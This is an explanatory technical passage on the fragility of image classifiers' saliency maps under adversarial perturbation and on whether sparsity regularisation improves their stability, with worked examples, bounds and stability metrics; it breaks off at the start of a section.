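# Stability of Saliency Maps Under Adversarial Perturbation, and Whether Sparsity Regularisation Helps

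## Saliency maps, adversarial perturbations and the kinds of sparsity

A saliency map, or attribution map, scores each pixel of an image for its influence on an image classifier's output. Laid over the image as a heat map, it gives a quick indication of which parts the classification depended on. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used three methods to compute such maps for a photograph that a neural network correctly labelled "trailer truck". They then changed each colour value in the photograph by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The two pictures look the same, and the network gave both the same label. But with all three methods, the focus of the map moved to a cloud above the truck.

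A doctor whose software labels a pathology image malignant may use the saliency map to choose where to take a biopsy. A perturbation that changes the map but not the diagnosis would be hard to notice. Sparser maps, with their scores concentrated on a few pixels, seem like a natural remedy, but researchers use "sparse" to mean several different things.

### From a classifier's output to a map

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, $x$, and returns one number, called a logit, for each possible class. Logits can be any real number, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns the logits $z_c$ into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which apply small learned filters across the whole image. Between layers, they usually apply ReLU, $\max(0, t)$, which keeps positive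 numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Write $f(x)$ for the logit of the predicted class. The input gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ is the list of derivatives of $f$ with respect to every input value, so it records how much the logit would change if one nudged each value slightly. Used directly as a map, it goes by the name of vanilla gradient:

$$\phi_{\text{VG}}(x) = \nabla_x f(x)$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified the method with a linear model. If the score is $w \cdot x + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the score at the image. Colour images have three values per pixel, so they kept the largest absolute value of the three derivatives. Computing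 the map takes a single backward pass through the network.

Because the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an image, it can miss a pixel whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated this with a network of one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, yet at $x = 2$ the function is flat and the gradient is zero. The vanilla gradient therefore gives no credit to the only input there is. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

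$$\phi_{\text{IG},i}(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 between the input and the baseline gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. For images the usual baseline is all black, so a black pixel scores zero whatever its role, because it does not differ from the baseline. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the same side effect for maps multiplied by the input. If a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, such a map will never highlight the ball.

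Studies also differ in the output they differentiate. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) uses the logit of the predicted class, as above. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) uses log-probabilities. These depend on the logits of all classes, so numerical results from the two papers are not directly comparable.

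SmoothGrad averages the vanilla gradients of many copies of an image, each with different random noise. Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change beyond 50 copies. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer, whose outputs form a stack of small grids called feature maps. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heat map of, for example, 14 by 14 cells.

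Attention maps come from vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from them using attention weights. The map shows how much weight each patch receives from an extra token that summarises the image. A common version, attention rollout, multiplies the weights through all the layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that the rollout result does not depend on which class has the highest logit. Gradient maps, which can also be computed for transformers, are by contrast always specific to a class.

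### Norms, budgets and two kinds of attack

To call a perturbation small, one needs a way to measure it. For a list of changes $\delta$, one number per input value, the literature uses three norms:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

Changing one value by 3 and another by −4 gives a perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of 7, an ℓ2 norm of 5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 4. The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation size allowed, usually measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Ghorbani and colleagues chose that norm because it tightly controls how much any single input value can change. The norm does not limit how many values change. An image 224 pixels square has 150,528 colour values. With a budget of 8, an attacker may change all of them by 8, which gives an ℓ1 norm of about 1.2 million.

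Many papers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so the same budget appears as 8/255. Budgets vary widely, even within one study. Bhusal and colleagues trained with ε = 0.1 on two sets of small images, about 25 times the 1/255 they used on a set of larger photographs.

Each norm has a dual norm, which gives the largest inner product a vector can have with a perturbation of unit size. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. To raise a linear score $w \cdot x + b$ as far as an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows, an attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, which raises the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, or $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$. Since $w$ is the gradient of the score, the gradient's ℓ1 norm measures how exposed the score is to this attack. Penalties on ℓ1 norms are also a standard way to get sparse solutions, and much of the interest in sparsity as a defence comes from this link.

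A prediction attack is a small input change designed to alter the predicted class. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that imperceptible perturbations could do this, and named the perturbed images "adversarial examples". In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), an unnoticeable perturbation changes a picture's label from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces this example.

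An attribution attack alters the saliency map and keeps the predicted class. Ghorbani and colleagues wrote it as a constrained search, where $I$ is the map and $D$ is some measure of the difference between two maps:

$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(I(x),\, I(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and the same predicted class}$$

An attacker may aim for any large change in the saliency map, or for a particular one. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) aimed for particular changes. They perturbed a picture of a dog until its map resembled that of a cat, and in another case until the map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They required all of the network's outputs to stay roughly the same, because a perturbation that preserves only the label may still shift the network's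 confidence, and some change in the map would then be reasonable. On VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, they attacked 100 images for each of six kinds of map. Every image kept its class, and the median change in the output was of the order of one thousandth.

Adversarial training was designed against prediction attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated it as a min–max problem over the network's parameters θ:

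$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label $y$. For each training image, the inner step searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed image. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no attack within the budget could succeed, but in practice the inner search only approximates that maximum.

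The formula has no term for the saliency map, so Lunk, Garreau and colleagues find it surprising that adversarially trained networks tend to have sparse maps (*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, 2026).

### Four things called sparsity

Papers on this subject use "sparse" to describe at least four different things, and much of the disagreement over whether sparsity helps comes from confusing them.

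Weight sparsity means that most of a network's learned weights are zero or close to it, typically because someone has pruned them. These weights are the same for every image. Activation sparsity means that most internal units output zero, or nearly zero, for a given image. ReLU produces some activation sparsity by default, since a unit with a negative input outputs exactly zero.

A sparse input gradient is one in which a few pixels account for most of the derivative, so the vanilla gradient map is itself concentrated. Lunk and colleagues try to explain this kind of sparsity. A thresholded map is sparse because someone deleted the low scores after computing it. Simonyan and colleagues did this in 2013 to locate objects, using the top 5% of scores as examples of the foreground, and Selvaraju and colleagues removed values below 15% of the maximum from Grad-CAM maps before drawing boxes around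 what remained. The "thresholded sparsity" that Lunk and colleagues report is instead the share of gradient components below a cutoff in an unedited map, so it describes the gradient.

In a linear classifier the gradient is the weight vector, so sparse weights and sparse gradients are the same thing. One hidden layer is enough to separate them. Take the two-layer network that Lunk and colleagues analyse:

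$$f(x) = b_0 + \sum_i a_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \nabla_x f(x) = \sum_{i \text{ active}} a_i w_i$$

The map is the sum of the active hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight $a_i$. A unit is active when its input is positive. Suppose there are four pixels and two hidden units with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, −1), and both output weights equal 1. When both units are active, the map is (2, 0, 0, 0), which has only one nonzero entry although none of the weights is zero. When only the first unit is active, the activations are sparser, but the map is (1, 1, 1, 1), spread evenly over the image. Sparse weights can also produce a dense map. With four hidden units, each connected to a different pixel, three quarters of the first layer's weights are zero, but the map covers every pixel if all four units are active.

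The two-unit network also shows that a sparse map can be unstable. If the input to the second unit is just above zero, a tiny perturbation can switch the unit off. The logit barely changes, but the map goes from one pixel to all four. Thresholding does not solve this problem, because keeping the top 5% of scores fixes only the number of pixels kept, not which ones. The thresholded maps of two nearly identical images can be equally sparse and have no pixels in common.

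### The question and the proposed remedies

Bhusal and colleagues list three properties that a trustworthy map should have: sparsity, stability under small perturbations, and faithfulness, which means that the highlighted pixels are the ones the model actually uses. Prediction robustness, the model's ability to keep its predictions correct under prediction attacks, is a separate property of the classifier. The question is whether pushing a network towards sparsity, in any of its four senses, makes its saliency maps more stable, and how it affects faithfulness and prediction robustness. The answer may depend on the type of perturbation. Bhusal and colleagues tested stability by adding random noise to the images, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues searched for the most damaging perturbation, and a map that is stable under random noise can still change under a perturbation chosen to damage it.

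Ghorbani and colleagues argued that the saliency maps for the original and perturbed images are both correct. Each shows the network's sensitivity at its own image, and they differ because that sensitivity changes quickly between the two images. Most proposed remedies therefore start by changing the network.

- Adversarial training fits the network to images perturbed, within the budget, to raise the loss as much as possible.
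- Explicit sparsity penalties add a term to the training loss that grows as the weights, the activations or the input gradients become less sparse.
- Smoother gradients come from replacing ReLU with a function that has no kink, or from training that limits input curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves.
- Correction after training leaves the learned weights alone and works on the map, for example by averaging it over noisy copies of the image or by deleting low scores.

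## How a small perturbation changes a saliency map

An attribution attack works much like a prediction attack. The attacker computes how a tiny change to each pixel would affect some measure of damage, takes a small step in the most damaging direction, and repeats. A prediction attack measures damage by the classifier's loss, while an attribution attack measures it by the difference between the new saliency map and the original. Ghorbani and colleagues introduced attribution attacks in 2017, and several later attacks follow the same procedure.

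### The attack, step by step

Ghorbani and colleagues attack a normalised map. For vanilla gradient, they take the absolute value of each derivative and divide it by the sum over all pixels:

$$I_j(x) = \frac{|\partial f(x) / \partial x_j|}{\sum_i |\partial f(x) / \partial x_i|}$$

The scores now add up to 1, so making the whole map brighter or darker does not count as a change. The attacker has to move importance from some pixels to others. They tried three versions of $D$, the difference between maps that the attack maximises, where $x_0$ is the original image:

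- The top-k attack lowers the total score of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest in the original map. If $B$ is the set of those pixels, $D = -\sum_{i \in B} I_i(x)$.
- The mass-centre attack shifts the map's centre of mass $C$, which is the average pixel position weighted by score. Here $D = \|C(x) - C(x_0)\|_2$.
- The targeted attack raises the total score inside a region $A$ of the attacker's choice, so $D = \sum_{i \in A} I_i(x)$. In the trailer truck photograph, $A$ was the cloud.

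A loop then searches for the perturbation:

$$x^{p} = \text{clip}_\varepsilon\Big(x^{p-1} + 0.5 \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x^{p-1})\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves every colour value up or down by 0.5, whichever raises $D$. The clip operation then keeps every value within ε of the original. With ε = 8, a value can reach the limit in 16 steps, and the experiments ran 300. The steps do not constrain the predicted class. After the last step, the algorithm discards the perturbed images that the network labels differently from the original and returns the one with the largest $D$ among the rest.

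The loop needs the gradient of $D$, and this causes a problem. $D$ depends on the map, and the map already consists of derivatives, so the gradient of $D$ involves second derivatives of the network. A ReLU network is linear in pieces, and the second derivative of a linear function is zero. For vanilla gradient, the sign of $\nabla_x D$ is therefore zero for every pixel, and the search never leaves the original image. To get around this, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus while computing the attack:

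$$\text{softplus}_\beta(t) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta t}\right)$$

Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU. A larger β makes its bend at zero sharper, so it matches ReLU more closely. The attacker uses the softplus network to find the perturbed image, which also works on the original ReLU network.

The replacement is unnecessary for the log-probability maps of Mehrpanah and colleagues. The log-probability of class $c$ is $z_c - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, and the second term is curved even when all the logits are linear. The second derivatives are therefore nonzero in an ordinary ReLU network, and the attack can use them directly.

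### What the attacks achieved

Ghorbani and colleagues ran the attacks on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, using SqueezeNet, a small pre-trained convolutional network. They also trained a convolutional network to 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of images 32 pixels square. They attacked vanilla gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on both datasets. DeepLIFT compares each internal unit's activation with its activation on a reference image, and passes the differences back to the pixels. As a baseline, they changed every pixel by plus or minus ε at random.

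At ε = 8, even the random-sign baseline reduced the average overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change to less than 30% for all three kinds of map. Two unrelated maps of a 224 × 224 image would overlap by about 2% by chance. The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced both the top-1,000 overlap and the rank correlation across all pixels far more than random signs did. The predicted label stayed the same for every image, and the network's confidence did not change significantly.

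A low overlap does not always mean the map looks different. Random sign perturbations changed small pockets of the map but left its overall shape largely intact. Of the measures they tried, the shift in the centre of mass matched the visible change best. The mass-centre attack produced the most visible changes. They give no averages for the targeted attack, because each image needs its own target region.

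Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack on both sets of images, probably because the map averages the gradient over 100 points between the baseline and the image. The perturbation has its full size only at the last point and shrinks to zero at the baseline.

SqueezeNet dates from 2016, but newer networks have the same weakness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues ran a top-k attack on eight networks, four convolutional and four based on transformers, using skin photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They allowed 100 steps and a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the budget of 8 above. To hold the class fixed, they penalised the attack for making the network less sure of its original label. On the convolutional networks, the structural similarity between the vanilla gradient maps before and after the attack,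 where 1 means identical, averaged between 0.27 and 0.45 depending on the network and the type of image. When they blurred the maps slightly and compared neighbourhoods instead of single pixels, the agreement was usually higher, between 0.44 and 0.76. Part of the change is therefore a reshuffling of scores among nearby pixels, which would matter less to a doctor choosing where to take a biopsy.

### Input curvature

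The input Hessian $\nabla^2 f(x)$, a matrix with one row and one column for each input value, collects the second derivatives that describe input curvature. For a small perturbation δ, the change in the vanilla gradient is approximately

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx \nabla^2 f(x)\, \delta$$

A linear classifier has a Hessian of zero, so its map is the same for every image and no perturbation can change it. In a ReLU network the Hessian of a logit is also zero almost everywhere, but the map can still change because all of the curvature is at the boundaries between the linear pieces, where a hidden unit switches on or off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the prediction as piecewise linear and the map as piecewise constant. A perturbation that crosses a boundary therefore bends the prediction slightly and makes the map jump.

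A classifier with only two pixels is enough to see this. Suppose the logit of the predicted class is

$$f(x) = \max(2x_1, 2x_2) = 2x_2 + \max(0,\; 2x_1 - 2x_2)$$

The second form shows that a single ReLU unit can produce this function. At the image (0.51, 0.50), the first pixel is larger, so the score is 1.02 and the gradient is (2, 0). Lowering the first pixel by 0.01, or about 2.6 on the 0–255 scale, and raising the second by the same amount gives (0.50, 0.51). The score is still 1.02, but the gradient is now (0, 2), so all the importance has moved from the first pixel to the second.

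Replacing the ReLU unit with softplus turns the maximum into a smooth function known as log-sum-exp:

$$f_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(e^{2\beta x_1} + e^{2\beta x_2}\right), \qquad \nabla f_\beta(x) = \big(2p,\; 2(1-p)\big), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta(x_1 - x_2)}}$$

With β = 10, $p$ is about 0.55 for the first image and 0.45 for the second, and the score is 1.08 for both. The table compares the maps using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

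| Function | Map at (0.51, 0.50) | Map at (0.50, 0.51) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 100 | (1.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 1.76) | 0.27 |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 10 | (1.10, 0.90) | (0.90, 1.10) | 0.98 |

The sparse map was unstable and the denser one is stable. The Hessian accounts for the difference. Near these two images, with β = 10, it is close to

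$$\nabla^2 f_\beta \approx \beta \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this by the perturbation (−0.01, 0.01) gives a predicted change of (−0.2, 0.2) in the map, which matches the table. Raising β both increases the curvature and makes the map sparser.

This does not mean that sparsity causes instability. The function $f(x) = 2x_1$ has the map (2, 0) everywhere, which is as sparse as a two-pixel map can be and perfectly stable, because the function has no curvature. Distance from a boundary also matters. At (0.60, 0.40), the map of the maximum stays at (2, 0) when each pixel changes by 0.01. But a deep network has many boundaries, and Ghorbani and colleagues argue that images close to them are the fragile ones.

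The same example shows why it matters whether a perturbation is random or adversarial. Changing each pixel of (0.51, 0.50) by plus or minus 0.01 gives four possible perturbations, and only one of them, lowering the first pixel and raising the second, flips the map. Randomly chosen signs therefore flip it one time in four, whereas an attacker who follows the curvature flips it every time. The choice of measure also matters, because even with β = 10 the highest-scoring pixel changes from the first to the second. The smooth map would therefore appear no more stable than the sparse one in a test that compared only the top pixel.

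Integrated gradients do not solve the problem here. With a black baseline, the first pixel stays larger than the second along the straight line from (0, 0) to (0.51, 0.50), so the gradient is (2, 0) throughout and the map is (1.02, 0). For the second image, the map is (0, 1.02).

### A bound for a single layer

Bhusal and colleagues derived a limit on how much the map can change in a model with one unit, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth activation function such as softplus. By the chain rule, the vanilla gradient is

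$$\phi_{\text{VG}}(x) = H'(w \cdot x)\, w$$

Let $x' = x + \Delta x$ be the perturbed image, and write $s = w \cdot x$ and $s' = w \cdot x'$. The weight vector is the same at both images, so the change in the map has length

$$\|\phi_{\text{VG}}(x') - \phi_{\text{VG}}(x)\| = |H'(s') - H'(s)| \; \|w\|$$

The mean value theorem gives a point ξ between $s$ and $s'$ where $H'(s') - H'(s) = H''(\xi)(s' - s)$. Here $|H''(\xi)|$ can be no larger than the greatest value of $|H''|$ anywhere, written $\sup |H''|$. Since $s' - s = w \cdot \Delta x$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits $|s' - s|$ to $\|w\| \, \|\Delta x\|$. Together, these steps give

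$$\|\phi_{\text{VG}}(x') - \phi_{\text{VG}}(x)\| \;\le\; \sup |H''| \cdot \|w\|^2 \cdot \|\Delta x\|$$

The map is stable if the activation function's slope changes slowly and the weights are small. For softplus, $\sup |H''|$ equals β/4, so the bound on the change in the map grows in proportion to β. For ReLU, the bound gives no limit because the slope jumps at zero.

The bound also holds for the two-pixel example, because the extra term $2x_2$ is linear and adds the same amount to both maps. The softplus unit has weights (2, −2), so $\|w\|^2 = 8$. With β = 10 and a perturbation of length 0.0141, the bound is 2.5 × 8 × 0.0141, or about 0.283, and the actual change is 0.282.

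The model that Bhusal and colleagues analyse, however, has no such extra term, and its vanilla gradient is always a multiple of $w$. The gradient's direction can therefore change only by reversing, which happens if $H'$ changes sign. With an activation function that only rises, such as softplus, the sign never changes. The bound therefore limits how much the map grows or shrinks, and every pixel's score changes by the same factor. Normalising the map, as Ghorbani and colleagues do in their attack, removes this change. Mehrpanah and colleagues likewise compare only the directions of maps, on the grounds that software usually normalises maps before displaying them. By their measure, the one-unit model would be perfectly stable.

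Moving importance between pixels requires at least one more unit whose weight vector points in a different direction. For a sum of units, $f(x) = \sum_i a_i H(w_i \cdot x)$, applying the same argument to each unit bounds the change in the map by $\sup|H''| \cdot \sum_i |a_i| \, \|w_i\|^2 \cdot \|\Delta x\|$. The map can change direction because a perturbation may raise the contribution of one unit and lower that of another. The bound does not distinguish changes in direction from changes in magnitude, and it contains no measure of sparsity.

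Bhusal and colleagues prove a similar result for integrated gradients with a baseline $u$:

$$\|\phi_{\text{IG}}(x') - \phi_{\text{IG}}(x)\| \le \left( \sup |H'| \, \|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2} \sup |H''| \, \|w\|^2 \, \|x - u\| \right) \|\Delta x\|$$

The first term arises because integrated gradients multiply the average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, and the perturbation changes that difference directly. Even a linear model's map therefore changes slightly after a perturbation.

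### Why the prediction can stay the same

For a single unit, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the same perturbation does the most damage to the map and to the score. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it is the same perturbation as for a linear score, and each importance score changes by the relative amount

$$\varepsilon \|w\|_1 \, \frac{H''(w \cdot x)}{H'(w \cdot x)}$$

If the ℓ2 norm of $w$ is fixed at 1, its ℓ1 norm can range from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to the square root of the number of inputs, when all weights have equal magnitude. The upper limit is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388 for a colour image 224 pixels square. They concluded from this that saliency maps for larger images should be more fragile, and their CIFAR-10 maps did change less under attack than their ImageNet maps. The comparison is weak evidence because the two networks also differed in architecture and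 training data.

The formula also gives a first reason to think that sparse weights might help, because they keep $\|w\|_1$ low, although the normalised map cannot change at all in the model it describes. In a network with several units, the ℓ1 norm of each unit's weights still limits how far the attacker can push that unit, but the effect on the map also depends on how the units combine.

With more units, the direction that changes the map fastest is generally not parallel to the one that changes the score fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues proved this for a two-layer network whose hidden units have mutually perpendicular weight vectors. The map changes fastest along the weight vector of the single hidden unit with the largest product of output weight, curvature and squared weight norm, whereas the score changes fastest along its gradient, which mixes the weight vectors of all the active units.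 Their proof does not give the angle between the two directions, but if $h$ units contribute equally to the gradient, the cosine of that angle is $1/\sqrt{h}$. For 400 units the cosine is 0.05, an angle of about 87 degrees.

The two-pixel example behaves the same way. With β = 10, the map changes fastest along (1, −1), which is about 84 degrees from the gradient, (1.10, 0.90). An attacker can therefore move along (1, −1) to change the map with little effect on the score.

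To check this in a trained network, Ghorbani and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network with softplus and measured the angle for 1,000 images. They describe the directions as orthogonal. This is partly expected, since two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. Whatever the reason, an attacker's perturbation aimed at the map will barely affect the prediction, and a defender who trains a network to resist changes in its predictions does not automatically cover the directions that change its maps.

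### Steering a map towards a chosen picture

Moving importance into a cloud requires control over one region. Dombrowski and colleagues reproduced an entire map of their choice. For each attack they picked two images at random, computed the saliency map $h^t$ of one, and perturbed the other until its map looked the same. Their loss has two terms, where $h$ is the map and $g$ is the vector of the network's outputs:

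$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma \, \|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

Gradient descent on the perturbed image $x_{\text{adv}}$ lowers the first term by bringing the image's map closer to the target. The second term penalises changes in the outputs, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The loss does not limit the size of the perturbation, so Dombrowski and colleagues checked afterwards, with three similarity measures and by eye, that the images still looked like the originals. As in the earlier attack, they replaced ReLU with softplus during the search. Gradually raising β from 10 to 100 gave slightly better results.

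The attack succeeded on all six kinds of map tested, including layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses its own rules instead of the plain gradient to pass scores backwards through the network. Three other convolutional networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, gave comparable results.

Their explanation is geometric. Images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the score constant, but the gradient, and with it the saliency map, changes direction wherever the surface bends. In the two-pixel example, the images with a score of 1.02 form two straight lines that meet at a corner at (0.51, 0.51). The two images lie on either side of the corner, so their gradients are perpendicular to each other.

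For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a bound on the normalised gradient $n(x) = \nabla g(x) / \|\nabla g(x)\|$, where $g$ now stands for the score of the predicted class alone:

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}| \; d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta C \; d(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface near the images $p$ and $p_0$, $d$ is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The path can be much longer than the straight-line distance. Around the corner in the example, the path is 0.02 long and the straight line is 0.014. The bound applies to the map's direction, so it covers the changes that the one-unit analysis leaves out. It holds only where the gradient does not come too close to zero. Because it is an upper limit, a strongly curved surface permits a large change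 but does not guarantee one. Lowering β reduces the limit, which is why Dombrowski and colleagues also proposed softplus as a defence.

### An attack without access to the network

All of these attacks need the network's gradients, which an outsider may not have. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, devised one that needs only the predictions and the saliency maps that a system returns. It has three stages:

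1. Find the class with the second-highest probability for the original image, and pick an image that the network assigns to that class with high confidence.
2. Compute the saliency map of this second image and select a fraction $k$ of its positive scores, starting from the highest.
3. Blend the colour values at those positions into the original image, giving the second image a small weight α.

The attack takes a single step and involves no search. If the network classifies an image as a dog and ranks cat second, the attacker faintly overlays the parts of a cat photograph that matter most for the label "cat". With α = 0.03, no colour value can change by more than about 8 on the 0–255 scale, the same limit as in the trailer truck example. With α = 0.15, the limit is 38 and the change can become visible.

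Pesce and colleagues tested two networks pre-trained on ImageNet, the convolutional ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16, and used Gaussian noise as a baseline. To measure how much a map changed, they added up the absolute changes in its scores and divided by the total of the original scores. On this scale, the flip from (2, 0) to (0, 2) is a change of 200%. The table gives their results for vanilla gradient maps with $k$ = 0.2.

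| Network | α | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.03 | 56.4% | 45.7% | 1.5 points |
| ViT-B16 | 0.03 | 57.7% | 30.3% | 0.9 points |
| ResNet-18 | 0.15 | 81.7% | 73.9% | 9.6 points |
| ViT-B16 | 0.15 | 119.4% | 75.0% | 6.5 points |

The transformer's predictions changed less than ResNet-18's, but its maps changed as much or more. Earlier research had found that transformers' predictions were more robust to noise, and Pesce and colleagues conclude that this robustness "doesn't seem to transfer" to explanations.

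The results support a narrower claim, because the two networks' vanilla gradient maps changed by very different amounts only under the stronger blend. Under the weaker blend they changed by almost the same amount, and under noise the transformer's maps changed less than those of ResNet-18 or about equally. On ResNet-18, the attack often changed the maps little more than noise did, and it changed DeepLIFT-based maps less than noise did when it altered very few pixels. With α = 0.03 and $k$ = 0.01, it changed those maps by 11.5%, compared with 15.1% for noise.

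A gradient-based attack gave the opposite ranking. Mehrpanah and colleagues searched for the perturbation that turned the gradient map furthest, and scored the result on a scale from 0 to about 2. The average score was 0.61 for a ResNet-50 and 0.11 for a ViT-B/16. They had trained both networks from scratch on a small subset of ImageNet and replaced the transformer's usual smooth activations with ReLUs. The ranking may therefore depend on the attack and the training as much as on the architecture.

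## How instability and sparsity are measured

Pesce and colleagues also measured the change in a map differently from Mehrpanah and colleagues. A map that keeps its shape and only becomes brighter has changed under the first measure but not under the second. Researchers have used at least ten measures of map stability, and two of them can rank the same networks in opposite orders.

### Comparing a map before and after

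Let $a$ be the map of the original image and $b$ the map after the perturbation, each with $n$ pixels. Top-k intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that stay in the top $k$. If $S_k(a)$ is the set of those pixels in map $a$, it equals

$$\frac{|S_k(a) \cap S_k(b)|}{k}$$

Rank correlations compare the order of all the pixels. For Spearman's ρ, one ranks the pixels in each map and takes the difference $r_i$ between the two ranks of pixel $i$. For Kendall's τ, one goes through every pair of pixels and counts the pairs that the two maps put in the same order, $n_+$, and in opposite orders, $n_-$:

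$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Both run from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Cosine similarity uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|_2 \, \|b\|_2}$$

Mehrpanah and colleagues scale both maps to length 1 and measure the distance between them, which equals $2\sin(\alpha/2)$ for maps at an angle α.

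The structural similarity index, SSIM, originated as a way to compare photographs. A small window slides over both maps, and at each position one computes

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a \mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

where μ is the mean of the scores in the window, σ² their variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance between the two maps. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows.

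For example, a row of six pixels might have the scores (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0). One perturbation might shift the map one pixel to the right, with the last score wrapping round to the front, to give (0, 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05). Another might instead reverse the map.

| Measure | Shifted by one pixel | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 intersection | 50% | 0% |
| Spearman | 0.14 | −1 |
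| Kendall | 0.33 | −1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| SSIM, whole row as one window | 0.17 | −0.86 |

Only the second pixel stays in the top two after the shift. The first pixel falls five places in the ranking and the other five rise by one place each, so the squared rank differences sum to 30 and ρ is 1 − 180/210. The five pairs that include the first pixel reverse their order and the other ten keep it, so τ is 5/15. The inner product of the two maps is 0.185 and each has a squared length of 0.285, so the cosine is 0.185/0.285.

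The top-$k$ intersection depends heavily on $k$. For the same shift, it is 0% at $k=1$, 67% at $k=3$ and 80% at $k=5$. Even 80% is below chance, because two random orderings of six pixels would share 83% of their top five on average.

Rank correlations have a different weakness. They give every pixel the same weight, which becomes a bigger problem as maps become sparser. In a 224 × 224 image, 96% of all pixel pairs consist of two pixels outside the 1,000 highest-scoring ones. If most of those pixels score close to zero, their order is largely noise, and a low correlation may mean only that the noise has changed.

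### Relating the change to the perturbation

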